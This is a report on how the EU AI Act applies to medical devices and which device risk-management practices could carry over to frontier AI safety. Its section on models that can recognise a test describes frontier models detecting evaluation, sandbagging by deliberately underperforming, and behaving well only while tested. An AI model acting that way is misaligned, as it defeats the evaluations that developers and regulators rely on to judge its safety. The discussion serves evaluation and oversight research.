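Annex I of the AI Act has two sections listing the product laws that bring AI into the high-risk category. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by the laws in Section B, and those laws must incorporate corresponding requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

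MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the industry association's account of the negotiations. The Commission proposed a delay but wanted the Act to keep applying directly. Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the product laws, while the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules. The Council's position prevailed for medical devices. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

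The final law gives device makers the following timetable.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act's processes with those of product law are due |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts limiting overlapping requirements are due |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due |
| Late January 2028 | Device notified bodies must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
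| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties apply to medical devices |

The acts due on 2 August 2027 could make the most difference. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and several other matters, but only where the product law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The risk management requirements seem likely to qualify, at least for health and safety, because the MDR already requires risk management. Requirements on logging and fundamental rights seem unlikely to qualify. The test compares the Act with the product law, so a manufacturer cannot count on the voluntary advice in TIR34971 to satisfy it.

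Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to such an act and can extend that by another three. If the Commission acts on the last permitted day, manufacturers might not know their final duties until February 2028, six months before those duties begin.

The Act will apply to devices already on the market by 2 August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, but they do not specify whether retraining an AI model is a significant design change. If it is, software that its maker retrains every few months could lose the exemption at the next update. If not, the exemption could last for years. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

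### The dispute over Section B

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the EU's two medical device regulations. The proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would move both to Section B, as the Omnibus did for machinery. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, an evaluation of the current rules found shortcomings that harm competitiveness, innovation and patient care.

MedTech Europe wants AI requirements for devices to come through the device regulations alone. During the Omnibus negotiations, it lobbied for this with COCIR, another industry association, and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies. They argue that the device rules are already rigorous, and that a second set of obligations adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without improving safety. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* also argues that Parliament's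 position on the Omnibus did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for devices.

The complaint about duplication is convincing for risk management, where Article 9 and ISO 14971 overlap, but less so for automatic logs and fundamental rights, where the Act adds requirements.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, opposes the move. In a press release of 30 September 2026, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, it warned of a "Sektor-Exit", in which the whole sector would leave the AI Act under cover of the device reform. The TIC Council, an international association of testing and certification companies, and the advocacy group Health Action International also oppose it. Testing companies have a commercial interest in independent assessment, and manufacturers have one in avoiding its cost.

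Team-NB, by contrast, says the choice between Section A and Section B does not affect the requirements that developers must fulfil. In Section A the requirements apply directly, and in Section B legislators would have transferred them into the general safety and performance requirements of the device regulations.

Whether Team-NB's view holds depends on how complete the transfer is. The Omnibus contains two models. For machinery, the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to write rules that reflect the Act's main requirements, keep a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. For civil aviation, the Commission only has to take the requirements "into account" when it adopts certain rules. Team-NB's view would be roughly right for devices under the machinery model but much less certain under the aviation one.

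Even the machinery model omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. Its list of provisions to carry over covers the requirements for AI systems and several duties of providers. Under Article 26, a hospital using the bleed software must monitor how it works, keep the logs it controls and assign competent people to oversee it. If devices move to Section B, those duties will no longer apply directly, and a device law aimed mainly at manufacturers may not replace them.

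The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with certain changes. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day by warning of fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act. Together, these accounts suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it, but they do not show what wording it adopted.

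Under either Section of Annex I, a device that no longer needed a notified body would generally stop being high-risk, because both Sections rely on the test in Article 6(1).

The full Parliament had not voted on the reform by 5 December 2026. The Council must also agree, and only months earlier it had insisted on keeping medical devices in Section A. Until a revision becomes law, the devices stay in Section A and manufacturers have to prepare for the high-risk requirements to apply from 2 August 2028.

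## What medical-device practice offers AI safety and what it lacks

The products discussed so far have a stated purpose, such as finding bleeds on head scans. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, and millions of people may use it for unrelated tasks. Its developer still has to work out what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable, as device makers have long had to do.

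Koessler and Schuett (2023) review risk assessment techniques for AI developers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power into a full procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of the process and, by design, proposes no solutions.

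Four medical-device practices seem most worth borrowing for AI safety: tracing each hazard to a specific harm, setting acceptance criteria before testing, judging risk by severity when the probability of harm is unknown, and combining outside review before release with monitoring afterwards.

### Tracing hazards to harms

Under ISO 14971, the maker of the bleed software has to connect a missed bleed to a delay and then to an injury. Frontier developers mostly stop earlier in this chain. Ziosi and colleagues report that they usually set their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, attach general harm scenarios to these thresholds, but these often omit circumstances outside the model, such as the likely attackers. This makes safeguards hard to calibrate because they aren't tied to a particular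 accident.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that frontier AI companies did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. He tested Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a complex system can become unsafe, and found that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends using it to supplement or check capability thresholds and model tests. Developers need to notice a cause before they can control it, although finding more causes doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

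Some older techniques transfer less well. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett recommended the fishbone diagram, which traces an event back to its possible causes, but warned that it works poorly for risks such as competition between developers. They also recommended lists of known AI risks, but cautioned that a long list can look more complete than it is.

The procedure described by Campos and colleagues comes closest to a device maker's risk file. The developer writes step-by-step scenarios of how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then chooses one measurable sign of danger and another that the safeguards work.

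In an invented example, a developer tolerates one successful model-assisted attack on a power grid every ten years. Criminals make 50 attempts a year, and experts judge that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would let 2% of those attempts succeed. That is one successful attack a year, so safeguards must stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If a stronger model raised the success rate to 10%, there would be five successful attacks a year without safeguards, which would then have to stop 98%. Once the developer has set the tolerance and the capability threshold, they determine how strong the safeguards must be.

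The experts' 2% estimate is the weak point, because no developer can run a test set of real attacks on power grids the way the maker of the bleed software can count missed bleeds in a test set. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, backed by measurements where possible. The strength of the safeguards is also uncertain, since many are new and have little or no record in real use. Still, outsiders can challenge a written estimate, which is harder when a developer sets only a capability threshold and leaves the same guess unstated.

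### Setting the limit before the results

Frontier developers already follow part of ISO's advice to set performance criteria before testing. Mylius reports that all the frontier companies have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which outsiders can compare with later results.

A capability threshold determines when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. In February 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. Other industries have numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly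 acceptable.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to write down criteria for acceptable risk that a reviewer can question, but it doesn't set a numerical risk tolerance. Frontier AI developers could adopt the same requirement now, though Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between its risk and that of a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If a developer accepts a 10% increase over the previous model each time, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise this way without anyone detecting it.

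Medical practice is an imperfect model here. The FDA's comparison of a new device with one already on sale can form a similar chain, because the older device may itself have reached the market through such a comparison. European transport regulation uses a stricter comparison, under which a new system may pose no more risk than the state of the art. The main danger seems to be allowing a small increase in risk at every comparison, which a fixed ceiling in the risk file would guard against.

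Setting limits early need not delay a release much. Campos and colleagues propose that developers write the scenarios, tolerance and thresholds before the final training run finishes. Afterwards, they would only need to measure the model and let testers look for dangers nobody had predicted.

### Judging by severity

When device makers cannot estimate the probability of a harm, they judge the risk by its possible consequences. Frontier developers often do the same, though informally. Their frameworks focus on AI abilities that could have extreme consequences, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons or speeding up AI research.

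For the short term, Campos and colleagues advise almost the reverse. They would describe severity in words and put a number on probability, as in "no more than a 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A device maker can usually say how bad an injury is but may not know how often it will happen, whereas a frontier developer often knows neither. Putting a number on the probability at least gives the developer a limit to defend.

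Severity alone helps a developer decide what to study first but is a poor guide to whether to release a model. The worst-case upper bound of 130 patients a year for the bleed software was far too high but still usable. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the upper bound could be millions of deaths, so no such model would ever pass a release test based on severity alone.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve this either, because it works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms are hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues mention an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. Whether such techniques suit frontier AI is largely untested.

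### Outside review and the record of recalls

A notified body can refuse to certify a device, and the FDA can refuse to clear it. Outside evaluators also test frontier models, but their findings usually inform the developer's own release decision. Ziosi and colleagues find that public reports of safety tests lack detail, which makes them hard for others to check. Campos and colleagues ask developers to commit not to interfere with or suppress outside findings.

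Whether AI developers should copy the device system depends partly on whether it catches failures. Two studies have examined US recalls of AI devices. For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for every AI device the agency had cleared. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. They also used problem reports from the FDA's adverse-event database and a second surveillance tool.

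| | Lee and colleagues | Ren, Fraser and Caiani |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Devices with no clinical evidence reported | 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the hazard of recall (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

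The share of early recalls in the 2025 study is about double that for all devices that took the same FDA route, 510(k), which does not require prospective testing on people. Lee and colleagues conclude that this route may overlook early failures. They counted 182 recall events, an average of three per recalled device, so a few products could account for much of the early share. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

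A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. But the study used public records, and the 2026 study found a similar recall rate.

The evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls is weaker than the 2025 result suggests. The later estimate also links clinical testing to fewer recalls, but its interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. Public companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall in the 2025 study, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect investor pressure. Public companies may also have more units in use, and so more customers to notice a fault.

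Problem reports may give some warning of a recall. In the 2026 study, devices flagged in the second surveillance tool had 4.28 times the hazard of recall (interval 1.01 to 13.10). Reports of incorrect use were associated with 3.33 times the hazard (0.97 to 10.71). Both estimates are very imprecise, and the same fault could cause the reports and the recall.

A recall means that a fault got past the review before release and somebody later caught it. Neither study includes faults that nobody noticed, such as missed bleeds at a hospital that never compares the software's results with final diagnoses. The recall rate is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of devices with serious faults.

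Less incident information is available for frontier AI than for medical devices. Public AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may favour events that attracted attention over the most severe or probable ones. Recalls also transfer only partly to AI, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot retrieve model weights that people have downloaded.

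### Britain's plan for staged approval

The UK is trying to make device regulation less dependent on a single approval. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent National Commission on healthcare AI in September 2025. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

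The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal for new models is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates of a learner driver. A new model would first be used under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation only after performing safely in real use. Lee and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme for the United States, in which clearance lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

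The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information and stronger enforcement powers. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, lists version control among the recommendations, so that regulators can trace which version of a device was in use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also reports recommendations for more regular performance reports, fines, and a way to authorise planned changes in advance. The Commission was concerned that many AI products reach patients as Class I devices on the manufacturer's own declaration, and said some may need more oversight.

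The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Most of the work of implementing them is still ahead. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

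Staged approval would suit frontier models better than a single decision, because developers update them often and users keep finding new uses for them. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, made a similar point about generative AI, saying regulators "can't rely on a single point of approval". But a trial in well-run hospitals involves users who want the product to work safely. A limited release of a frontier model to trusted customers would reveal many ordinary mistakes but very little about how criminals would use it.

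### The exclusion of large language models

ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes large language models and generative AI, the technology behind frontier AI. The abstract of ISO's August 2025 draft did not contain this exclusion, but the scope clause of the February 2026 draft did, and it remains in the published specification.

NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" and, on a strict reading, self-contradictory, because large language models are trained on data and so fit the specification's own definition of machine learning. The charge of self-contradiction goes too far, since a document can define a broad category and then exclude part of it. NSF's stronger objection is practical: it can be unclear whether the exclusion applies to a particular device. For example, a device might use a language model only to choose between "bleed" and "no bleed", or a generative model only to remove noise from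 a scan. The manufacturer has to decide whether the exclusion covers its device and justify that decision in the risk file.

NSF also points out that the specification assumes a limited set of outputs and a right answer to test them against. The bleed software fits because it either flags a scan or doesn't, and a radiologist can establish whether there was a bleed. If a language model wrote the whole radiology report, many wordings could be correct, and a single sensitivity figure would not show that a report had described the bleed properly but added a tumour that wasn't there.

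The exclusion is defensible. According to NSF, most machine-learning devices on the market fit the specification's assumptions. Stating the exclusion openly is also safer than giving advice that manufacturers might apply to systems it doesn't suit. ISO 14971 still applies to a medical device that contains a language model, but the manufacturer has to apply it without the new guidance.

### Purpose, misuse and harm to society

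ISO 14971 starts from a product's intended use, but general-purpose models have more than one. Ziosi and colleagues describe how other companies adapt these models and build them into their own products, which makes it harder to distinguish developers from users. A company that turns a general model into a diagnostic product can write a normal device file for that product. The model's developer cannot do this for every customer's use, though it could prepare files for the uses it promotes and the misuses it considers most dangerous.

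Device makers consider misuse by people who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards, such as a tired doctor who misreads an unflagged scan. A criminal whose request is refused, however, will rephrase it or switch to another model, so the rate at which safeguards fail in testing may be a poor guide to how often they fail in later months. Device makers also manage cybersecurity risks, where attackers adapt in the same way, and that experience is probably more useful to frontier developers than the analysis of ordinary misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

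The medical-device definition of harm does not obviously cover a gradual loss of trust in the news or mass unemployment. Capability thresholds also handle such harms badly, because a test of the model alone may not reveal them. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and economic harm, but Ziosi and colleagues report that serious conceptual problems remain. Ten companies could also each keep their own model's risk within an acceptable limit while the combined risk was unacceptable, and a risk file for one product would not show this.

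### Models that can recognise a test

Device testing relies on the product behaving the same in the laboratory and in the hospital when the inputs are similar. The bleed software cannot detect that a scan belongs to a test set, but a frontier model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. Ziosi and colleagues warn that more capable systems might undermine the accuracy of their own assessments, especially when they act as agents. OpenAI's safety framework covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

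If a model behaves well only while under test, a developer could set a strict limit a year in advance and still approve a dangerous model. This possibility weakens the case for borrowing acceptance criteria from medicine. It also makes it more important to monitor models in real use and to design tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work. Judging by their published scope and contents, neither TIR34971 nor ISO/TS 24971-2 addresses this problem.

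Even without deception, a test can miss what a model is able to do. Evaluators may give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, and small changes in prompt wording can change the result.

### The autonomy scale and AI agents

Annex D of ISO/TS 24971-2 has an autonomy scale that looks more promising for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. NSF reports that the scale runs from Level 0, manual support, to Level 5, full autonomy with continuous learning. The annex also draws on an IEC report that breaks a device's work into functions. A manufacturer can ask whether a person or the device performs each function, such as selecting a treatment.

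The same questions apply to an agent that writes software. It might generate and select a change by itself but need a person's approval to install it. Asking these questions would make developers look at what a model is allowed to do as well as what it is able to do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, frontier safety frameworks currently pay less systematic attention to access and deployment settings than to capabilities.

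An autonomy level would have to describe each deployment, though, because a single rating for the model would be misleading. A device's maker largely settles how autonomous it is before sale, while a customer can change an agent's permissions in a minute. One person may approve every command, and another may let the same model run overnight.

Level 5 also combines unsupervised operation and continuous learning, which can occur separately. An agent can work for hours without supervision while its model stays fixed, and a device can learn continuously while a doctor approves every action. The degree of autonomy also does not indicate how much harm a failure could cause. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that pays invoices could be at the same level, so a risk file for an agent would also need to list the accounts, tools and other agents it can reach.
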